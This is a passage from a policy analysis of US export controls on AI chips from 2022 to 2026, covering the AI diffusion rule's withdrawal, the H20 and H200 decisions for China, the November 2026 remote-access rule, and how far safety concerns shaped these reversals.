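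The official reasons for the diffusion rule emphasized misuse more than those for earlier rules had. The preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces in part, begins with the need for American technological leadership. It then describes how a model trained on chemical or biological data could "enable non-experts to design and produce such weapons at low cost", and cites a Department of Homeland Security report on the danger. The December 2024 rule had covered this concern in part of one sentence. BIS's press release and the White House fact sheet repeat the warnings about weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but neither mentions loss of control.

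The exemption for published weights is hard to reconcile with the worry about misuse, since a terrorist can download a published model but not a closed one. BIS had a reasonable argument for part of the exemption, because requiring a licence for a closed model is pointless when a better one is free online. But that argument does not justify letting a developer publish a new and more dangerous model without a licence.

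### The case against the rule

Nvidia and Oracle, which both stood to lose sales, attacked the rule as soon as they learned what was in it. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, wrote that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would do nothing for American security because it covered technology that was already widely available. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at Oracle, argued that it would give Chinese companies most of the world market. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip companies' trade group, also criticized the rule, but accepted in its formal comments that April that export controls were an important tool for national security.

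The complaint about secrecy was partly fair, because BIS issued the rule before taking public comments. But BIS gave companies 120 days to comment and prepare, which it had not done in October 2022, and the White House said it had spent ten months consulting industry, Congress and allies. The administration also said most buyers would hardly notice the rule, since the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. Most orders were that small, but they did not account for most of the chips, which go to a few very large buyers.

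Whether the rule would have helped Chinese companies depends on whether customers had another supplier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* judged that Huawei couldn't replace Nvidia in the short term because it was one or two generations behind in chip performance and manufacturing. Later figures support this. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which would fill the basic allocations of fewer than 18 countries even if Huawei sold nothing in China. CSIS was more concerned about how middle-tier countries would adapt over the long run. A country that expects Washington to ration its computing power has a reason to look for another supplier, even if finding one takes ten years.

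Allied governments had the strongest complaint. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members on Russia's border, to feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

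Gibson Dunn explains that BIS put even friendly countries in the middle tier if it thought their governments had not yet adopted controls like America's on chips and computing power. This test put Poland under the same basic limit as countries that American officials suspected of letting chips leak to China, though Poland could have doubled its allocation by adopting such controls. BIS could have avoided much of the anger by adding a few more allies to the top tier and leaving the rest of the rule unchanged.

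In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supported the rule, conceded that overly broad or complex rules can stifle legitimate trade and strain relations with allies. It asked for a simpler successor that would still steer where American computing power went, put strict import limits on countries that failed to uphold American controls, and protect important models stored abroad from theft.

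### The withdrawal in May 2025

In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the new administration to face the same security pressures and economic incentives that had led to the rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and Gibson Dunn advised them to prepare because it thought enough of the rule would survive to make that worthwhile. Both wrote before the administration had decided what to do.

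On 13 May, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kharon, a firm that analyses trade risks, noted that these reasons matched the industry's criticisms. Jeffery Kessler, who led BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and called the previous administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

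Kessler said the Trump administration wanted to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The Biden administration had wanted much the same. It thought rationing chips would give other countries a reason to accept American security standards, while the Trump administration thought rationing would offend those countries and make American companies lose business. In the announcement, the Trump administration didn't discuss the security standards for model weights or say whether it planned to keep them.

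BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists:

- One warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend models. American law forbids dealing in goods that somebody has made or exported in breach of the controls, and BIS suspected that this applied to the Ascend chips.
- A policy statement dealt with the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. It reminded sellers and cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
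- The third described how smugglers divert chips and what checks companies should make on their customers.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* stressed that these documents gave companies more to check. But the policy statement didn't ban ordinary commercial rentals, so a Chinese company could still rent the chips in Malaysia to train a chatbot.

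BIS also promised to publish a regulation formally repealing the rule and to issue a replacement later. It gave no timetable and didn't describe the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

### Eighteen months without a repeal

For the next year and a half, the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce most of it, which caused a legal problem. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. In January 2025 BIS moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the paragraph that contained the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, some exporters wondered whether the older one still applied.

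BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated 31 May 2026, that the older requirement still applied because it predated the diffusion rule. At the time, an exporter generally needed no licence to sell servers to a Malaysian company, but it did need one if the buyer was the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The guidance did not apply if the Malaysian company bought the servers and rented them to the Chinese one, because it did not transfer the chips to the Chinese company.

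*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concluded that the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. Any that had shipped chips to Chinese subsidiaries on that assumption had probably broken the law. BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that BIS did not define the term.

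BIS seems to have published the formal repeal only in November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, cites the repeal's location in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Legal accounts of a new rule from that month support this, since they describe BIS as restoring the country-based requirements that applied before January 2025, which would make little sense if the worldwide requirement were still in place.

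### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which is unusual for an export control. BIS said the rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. It referred to "super intelligence" chips where earlier rules had said AI, but its stated reasons were circumvention and national security.

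A scandal at Nvidia also partly explains the timing. Jensen Huang had stepped down as its chief executive a few days earlier, after reports about his conduct and his links to an associate at a company called Megaspeed. The associate reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

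Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes for data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter only has to report the sale. The rule also tightened the checks that chip factories make on their customers.

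BIS said it chose the countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. The four South-East Asian countries were predictable choices, since Chinese companies were already renting or smuggling chips in the region, but Brazil was a surprise. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the rule doesn't explain Brazil's inclusion, and the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, where developers are building a data centre for TikTok, which ByteDance created.

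| Part of the January 2025 rule | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for chips worldwide | Restored for five countries, alongside the countries that needed licences before 2025 |
| Restrictions on renting computing power to Chinese companies | Restored in a different and probably broader form |
| National limits on the number of chips | Not restored |
| Share of computing power that approved operators must keep in trusted countries | Not restored |
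| Licences for the weights of closed models | Not restored |
| Security standards for weights stored abroad | Not restored |

The new rental restriction may be stronger than the one the Trump administration abandoned. The 2025 rule was aimed at training the largest closed models and allowed Chinese companies to rent chips for running finished models. The new restriction depends on whether a data centre provides a significant amount of computing power, whatever the customer uses it for. But the old restriction would have taken effect in May 2025, and in the 18 months between the two, Chinese developers trained some of their best models on rented chips. It is hard to say how much of this training the 2025 rule would have prevented, because BIS would have had to enforce it in dozens of countries.

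The country list is weaker than the worldwide requirement. A smuggler who used to buy through Malaysia can look for a country outside the five on the list, and BIS then has to notice and add it, as it had to do before 2025. But Poland and most other allies can buy as many chips as they like, which removes the main diplomatic objection to the rule.

American companies have gained the most freedom. The 2025 rule would have let an American cloud company put at most 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia, and only in data centres that met the security standards. The company can now build there without a licence or a limit, and it can store the weights of its best closed model there without meeting the rule's standards against theft.

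## Why were H20 sales banned, then allowed, and how did the H200 follow?

In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration was abandoning the diffusion rule's worldwide limits but tightening controls on China. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 there without a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in December it approved sales of the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast. Officials defended these sales mainly by citing trade talks, competition from Huawei and the benefits of keeping Chinese developers on American technology. Chinese companies received fairly few of the approved chips, largely because Beijing held back purchases.

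### Three versions of one chip

The H20, H100 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) describes it as essentially a memory-heavy H100. Saif Khan was one of the White House officials behind the 2022 controls. Nvidia made the H20 for China. It disabled 41 percent of the processor's cores, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*, leaving the chip able to do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

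| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 | 3,350 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 69 |

The last column gives the highest speed the memory allows for the 70-gigabyte model described earlier. An A100 can run that model at about 28 tokens a second.

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and the 2023 rule's lower tier starts at 2,400. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needed a licence or a notification if its performance density was 3.2 or more. The H20's density is about 2.9, so it fell just below both limits. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100.

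### Weak for training, strong for running models

During training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once. It reads each parameter from memory and uses it for all of those tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic, which the H20 does slowly. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1. At 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would finish that work in about 12 days, while 10,000 H20s would take about 78.

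When a finished model answers a single user, memory bandwidth sets the speed, because the chip does only two operations with each parameter it reads. Serving more users at once gives the processor more to do. With parameters of one byte each, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the number of users is:

users = operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)

This comes to 37 users for the H20, 206 for the H200 and 295 for the H100. The H20 is faster than the H100 with fewer than 37 users, but with many more, its slow processor limits its speed and the H100 is faster.

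Long reasoning favours the H20 over the H100 because a model also keeps a record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads it for each new token. Users share the model's parameters, but each needs a separate cache. Suppose each user's cache takes up 5 gigabytes after thousands of tokens of reasoning. An H100 holding the 70-gigabyte model has room for only two such users and produces about 84 tokens a second in total. An H20 has room for five and produces about 210, while an H200 has room for 14 and produces about 480.

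In practice, operators spread large models over several chips, so the H100 performs better than this example suggests. But the example shows why a chip that seemed harmless in 2023 worried people in 2025. Reasoning models such as R1 generate a lot of text before they answer, and agents generate even more. Developers also train these models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Much of that training consists of generating text, so a country with plenty of H20s can use them for part of it.

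### The April ban

On 9 April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia a letter restricting sales of the H20 and chips of equivalent performance. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for certain goods, without the government publishing a regulation. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on 15 April and said the government was concerned that the chips might be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer. It warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges for H20s it had already made or promised to buy from suppliers. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some materials.

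The supercomputer explanation matches the reasoning behind the 2022 rule, which restricted any chip meant for such machines. After DeepSeek released R1 in January, some analysts had also argued that the controls should cover chips used to run models, so that China couldn't offer DeepSeek's models to hundreds of millions of people.

The timing suggests that the ban was also meant as leverage in the trade dispute. Rhodium Group points out that the letter imposing it went out on the day the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, shortly after China had put seven rare earths on its export control list. In July officials began saying that they had always meant the ban as a bargaining chip. They hadn't said so in April, and by July they had a reason to make the reversal look planned. But they had never followed the letter with a published rule, which made the ban easy to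 withdraw and is consistent with their claim.

Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries for years, from "transactional" ones that the government expects to trade away. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment are foundational. The ban on chip-design software, which the United States imposed and then lifted during the trade talks that spring, was transactional. It is hard to tell which kind the H20 ban was meant to be, because the government first justified it on security grounds and later lifted it as a concession.

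### The July reversal

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that the licences would be granted.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave several reasons for allowing the sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* quotes him as saying that the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can build, and should sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". He also said the sales were part of the negotiations over rare earths.

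The addiction argument depends mostly on software. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for controlling its chips, and moving those programs to Huawei's system takes time and causes errors. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei earns less and has fewer users to find faults in its software. Rhodium Group agrees that most Chinese developers would prefer Nvidia for now, but notes that Huawei was working on software that would let CUDA programs run on its own chips.

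H20 sales would weaken Huawei only if they took customers from it. Suppose Chinese companies want computing power equal to 3 million H100s in a year and Huawei can make a third of that. Nvidia could sell them the other two thirds without taking any orders from Huawei. Both McGuire and the Institute for Progress thought China was in roughly this position, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. Beijing can also require state companies to buy Chinese chips. American sales might still slow the development of Huawei's software by giving developers less reason to work on it, but the effect would be much smaller than Lutnick suggested.

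Lutnick's policy of staying one step ahead also gives China a reason to support its own chipmakers. If Washington allows exports of better chips each time Huawei improves, Beijing's subsidies help China get better domestic chips and then access to better American ones. Rhodium Group made this point in July 2025, five months before the H200 decision.

Rare earths are the most plausible explanation for the timing. China had slowed licences for rare-earth magnets, which threatened factories around the world, and the administration badly needed the licensing to resume. But the month before, after trade talks in London, Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Either the administration changed its position within weeks or one of the two secretaries described it wrongly.

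### Two letters against the sales

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to object to allowing H20 sales again. He thought the government had been right to ban the chip, because China would use it for AI that strengthened its armed forces, censored its people and competed with American companies. In speeches the following week, he proposed basing export limits on what Chinese companies could already make rather than on comparisons with other American chips.

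Lutnick also compared the H20 with Chinese chips, but he wanted to sell China something slightly better than it could make, while Moolenaar regarded any such chip as a gain for China. It was hard to say whether the H20 was better than China's chips. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about five times the H20's theoretical computing speed, but the H20 had roughly 25 percent more memory bandwidth.

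On 28 July, twenty national security experts also wrote to Lutnick. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Diana Banks Thompson, a defence official under President Obama. They called the sales a strategic mistake, described the H20 as "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", and warned that it would help China modernise and expand its armed forces, Nextgov reported. Democrats in Congress sent separate letters, including one led by Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee.

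According to news coverage, Moolenaar's letter and the experts' letter warned of a stronger Chinese military and a smaller American lead. The coverage doesn't mention loss of control over AI or the idea that a lead would give American developers time to work carefully. Like safety advocates, the experts believed that chips determine the lead, but they reportedly wanted to protect America's "economic and military edge".

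Nvidia replied that the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that selling it would help America win the support of developers worldwide. The military claim is hard to believe as a general statement, since an army can use a chatbot or an image-recognition model as easily as a company can. The experts' claim about frontier capabilities was somewhat strong for a chip that trains models so slowly, but it was reasonable if they were thinking of reasoning models, which need a lot of computing power to write their answers.

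### A deal for 15 percent, and few buyers

In August the administration said that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. This was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. Fortune (2025) reported that by late August the government still hadn't published a regulation for the arrangement.

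Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. It estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" problems were resolved. Its H20 sales that quarter were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call.

By then, the main obstacle was Beijing. Two weeks after the reversal, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in the H20. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already gave the Chinese government grounds to keep the chip out of data centres, and Khan and colleagues write that regulators later banned imports of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D. Chinese buyers had also learned from the H20 that Washington could approve a chip, ban it and approve it again within two years. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*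 describes Chinese commentators who later cited this as proof that the US could quickly withdraw access it had granted.

McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 to get a better chip. Washington did offer one next, whether or not Beijing had planned this.

### The H200 decision

Blackwell, the successor to Hopper, was Nvidia's newest chip generation in late 2025. Nvidia wanted to sell China a reduced Blackwell chip called the B30A, with about half the performance of the best Blackwell chip. Trump refused in November, saying he would let only the United States have the most advanced chips. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 instead, in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. The decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

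The H200 belonged to the previous generation of chips, Hopper, but was still very useful. Khan and colleagues found that 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly known AI clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025. Developers had typically used each generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. The H200 also had 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, which the administration had refused to approve, so the H200 was the better chip for some kinds of work.

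Price matters more than the speed of a single chip, because a company can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Khan and colleagues estimated that Chinese developers could use H200s to match an American training cluster for about 50 percent more. Running models on H200s cost about the same as on Blackwell chips for many tasks, and up to five times as much for the tasks that suit Blackwell best. The Chinese government already subsidises its chip industry and could easily cover some of the difference.

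Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to McGuire, worry about Huawei was part of the reason for the decision.

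Competition from Huawei was a weaker argument for selling the H200 than it had been for the H20. Huawei did not plan to make an equally good chip until the end of 2027. On paper, the H200 did arithmetic about a third faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C. The real difference was larger, because DeepSeek's researchers had found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. If the United States wanted to stay just one step ahead, it didn't need to sell a chip that Huawei expected to take two years to match.

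### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X is just below the TPP limit, at about 20,900, and has a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS probably chose the numbers with that chip in mind. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the limit.

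This was the first time BIS included memory bandwidth in its test for a complete AI chip, but the limit is so high that it would not have stopped the H20.

The looser policy covers only buyers in mainland China and Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the same companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Alibaba could apply to receive H200s in Hangzhou but would normally be refused them in Singapore. The chips' location makes little difference to the risk of loss of control, but enforcement is harder in Hangzhou because American officials have much less power to inspect a data centre there than in Singapore.

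An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider its application case by case:

- It has to show that American customers won't wait longer for their own chips, and that it isn't taking factory capacity away from them.
- The processing power it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has sold of the same chip in the United States since launch.
- An independent American laboratory has to check in the United States that the chips perform as described. It can test a sample from each batch.
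- The chips can't be for military or intelligence use. The buyer has to screen its own customers, describe its physical security, and disclose any remote users from China and seven other countries.

IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes the H200 rules in its subtitle as "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement". Much of the evidence has to come from the Chinese buyer. The exporter passes on the buyer's description of its own screening procedures, and BIS says it will "routinely" check some of the exporter's statements by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly argues that how well the controls work will depend more on credible audits than on how strict the rules look as written.

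One condition could restrict the spread of powerful open models if BIS enforced it literally. A Chinese cloud provider that rents out the chips must promise that neither it nor its customers will transfer the weights of any model trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name. Chinese developers often publish their weights for anyone to download, which would seem to break this promise, but BIS did not explain how the condition applies to publication. None of the conditions requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

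The 25 percent charge is an import tariff, imposed separately from the BIS rule. Collecting it on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States before shipping them to China, because the looser policy covers only exports from the United States and requires laboratory testing there. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule. If an H200 costs about $30,000, the government would collect about $7,500 on each one.

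### How much computing power could the rule have added?

China may buy up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American customers, which would allow 850,000 for China. Including AMD's chip brings the limit to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The limit would rise with further American sales, but only slowly, because most American buyers had moved on to Blackwell in 2025.

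Institute for Progress (2026) put the limit at up to a million chips and calculated that they would provide about four times as much computing power as China could produce domestically that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's supply is much higher, partly because it includes chips with foreign or slower memory. On that estimate, 850,000 H200s would roughly double what Huawei could supply.

To see how this affects the American lead, suppose that in 2026 American companies add computing power equal to 20 million H100s and Chinese companies, without any licensed H200s, add 2 million. This 10-to-1 ratio matches the Institute for Progress's projection with smuggling at its usual rate. The table uses the earlier formula, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year.

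| H200s sold to China in a year | US–China ratio of new compute | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | None |
| 850,000 (the limit as CNAS estimates it) | 7 | 7 weeks |
| 2 million (reported Chinese orders) | 5 | 3 months |
| 3 million (McGuire's example) | 4 | 4 months |

The volume limit is one of the rule's most useful conditions because it prevents most of the damage unlimited sales would do. Khan and colleagues estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would add 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China in 2026, and that unlimited H200 sales could reduce this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

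If the United States also stopped chip smuggling, selling the same 850,000 chips would shorten its lead by four months instead of seven weeks, because China would start from about 650,000 H100 equivalents, for a ratio of 31. Licensed sales might partly replace smuggled or rented chips, which would make their effect smaller. The calculation also assumes that sales continue at the same rate. If they stopped after a year, the effect would fade as both countries bought newer chips.

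In March 2026 the administration was considering a limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, PC Gamer reported, citing Bloomberg. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted twice that many. A company with 75,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. The diffusion rule would have restricted closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is about 25 times what DeepSeek used for R1.

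### What China bought in 2026

According to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 when BIS issued the rule in January. By May the United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing also had to let the chips in and was slow to do so.

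In July Chinese officials told some companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. They wanted the companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips where possible. This division makes sense for Beijing because Nvidia's chips are hardest to replace in training, while running models gives Huawei a large and steady market. It also means that Chinese developers would depend on American chips mainly for training, the work the United States most wants to restrict.

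Nvidia had made its first small deliveries of H200s to China by late July, but large orders were still held up in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that the first deliveries made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products. At about $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 H200s, and the first deliveries could have added at most another 30,000.

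That total is hard to reconcile with a report from early November. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high. The same report also said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, which fits the sales figure better.

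If about 100,000 chips reached China's developers, the American lead shrank by roughly a week on the assumptions in the table. If Beijing let in the reported stockpile as well, the lead would shrink by about six weeks in total. With 10,000 H200s, a company would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could repeat DeepSeek's R1 training in 12 days. So the deliveries were useful for experiments and medium-sized models, but they did not bring any one buyer close to the largest American training runs.

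The shortage pushed up prices inside China. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before. A server with smuggled Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special approval, for more than $35 billion. If each card is only as fast as an H20, the order would match about 450,000 H200s in computing speed. The limits on the H200 therefore cover only part of what Nvidia could supply to China.

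On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She had taken over the week before, when Huang resigned while facing allegations about his conduct. She didn't explain the decision. The scandal may have contributed, as may Beijing's import limits, since there was little point in sending more chips to a full warehouse. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said only that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

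Two days later BIS's new rule on data centres in other countries took effect but left the January policy on the H200 in place. If Beijing admitted more of the chips, Nvidia could resume shipments under that policy without a new decision from Trump.

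## What do the reversals show about the weight safety carried?

The table compares the reasons officials gave for the main AI chip decisions from October 2022 to November 2026, either in the announcement or in the rule's opening explanation. The government published no rule for the two H20 decisions, so those rows rely on Nvidia's account of the ban and on officials' public statements.

| Decision | Main stated reason | Loss of control | Misuse | Military use | Trade or market share |
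|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, first chip rule | China's military modernisation and surveillance | No | State surveillance only | Yes | No |
| October 2023, new thresholds | Military uses of frontier AI, evasion of the first rule | No | Only in a reply to a comment | Yes | No |
| December 2024, memory and equipment | China's military and its drive for its own chip industry | No | Part of one sentence | Yes | No |
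| January 2025, AI diffusion rule | Misuse, security and American leadership | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| April 2025, H20 ban | Chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer | No | No | Implied | No |
| May 2025, diffusion rule abandoned | Innovation, regulatory burden and relations with other countries | No | No | No | Yes |
| July 2025, H20 sales allowed | Competition with Huawei, rare earths | No | No | No | Yes |
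| December 2025 and January 2026, H200 sales allowed | American jobs and technology | No | No | Only as a condition of sale | Yes |
| November 2026, rented computing power | Evasion of the chip controls, weapons and spying | No | By foreign governments only | Yes | No |

Officials did not give loss of control as a reason for any of the nine decisions. The November 2026 rule refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" because an executive order had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in a footnote to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The dangers BIS listed were better weapons, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

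Officials cited or implied military use in all six decisions that tightened the controls, and trade or market share in all three that loosened them. The table needs careful reading because the law requires people who want to restrict a chip to talk about security, while those who want to sell one are unlikely to volunteer a danger. The law also encourages talk of leadership. The diffusion rule, in FR Tracker's copy, quotes the Export Control Reform Act's statement that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology.

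### Three readings

The simplest reading is that safety never mattered much and both administrations based the controls on rivalry with China. If so, we would expect officials to tighten the rules when they think China is gaining and loosen them when they care more about getting something else from Beijing. We would also expect them to show little interest in using the US lead to slow AI development.

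Another possibility is that safety mattered to particular people in the Biden administration and stopped mattering when they left in January 2025. If so, safety provisions and safety language should disappear from that date, and the controls should get looser until somebody with similar worries takes over.

Or officials in both administrations may have wanted a lead but disagreed about how to keep it. Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's fixed limit "freeze-in-place". The Trump administration argued that the limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei's chips reached it. On this reading, the Trump administration should sell chips that Chinese companies can nearly match, hold back the best ones, and keep restricting the machines China needs to make its own.

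### Did safety leave with the Biden officials?

The break in January 2025 was mostly in what officials said about misuse. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the diffusion rule, it warned about "malicious actors" as well as hostile countries, and its head, Alan Estevez, said in the press release that export controls were a "unique tool" for a technology with both civilian and military uses. Four months later, the new administration's announcement mentioned only adversaries. The worry that AI might help a non-expert build a biological weapon, which BIS had described at some length in January, has not been a main reason for any chip decision since. The security standards for model weights also disappeared.

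The strictness of the controls fits this reading much less well. The April 2025 ban came less than three months after the Biden officials left, and it covered a chip they had let Nvidia sell for more than a year. The November 2026 rule restricts renting more broadly than their rule would have. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the aim was "to safeguard critical American technology". Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend since 2022 of BIS expanding the controls "in fits and starts". If the controls had depended on the safety worries of a few people who left in January 2025, this trend should have ended when they left.

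Individual officials still mattered for other reasons. The week before the November rule, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspected of passing chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The change in who wrote the rule did make the policy stricter, but the new drafters were worried about China getting round the controls.

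### Did both administrations want the same lead?

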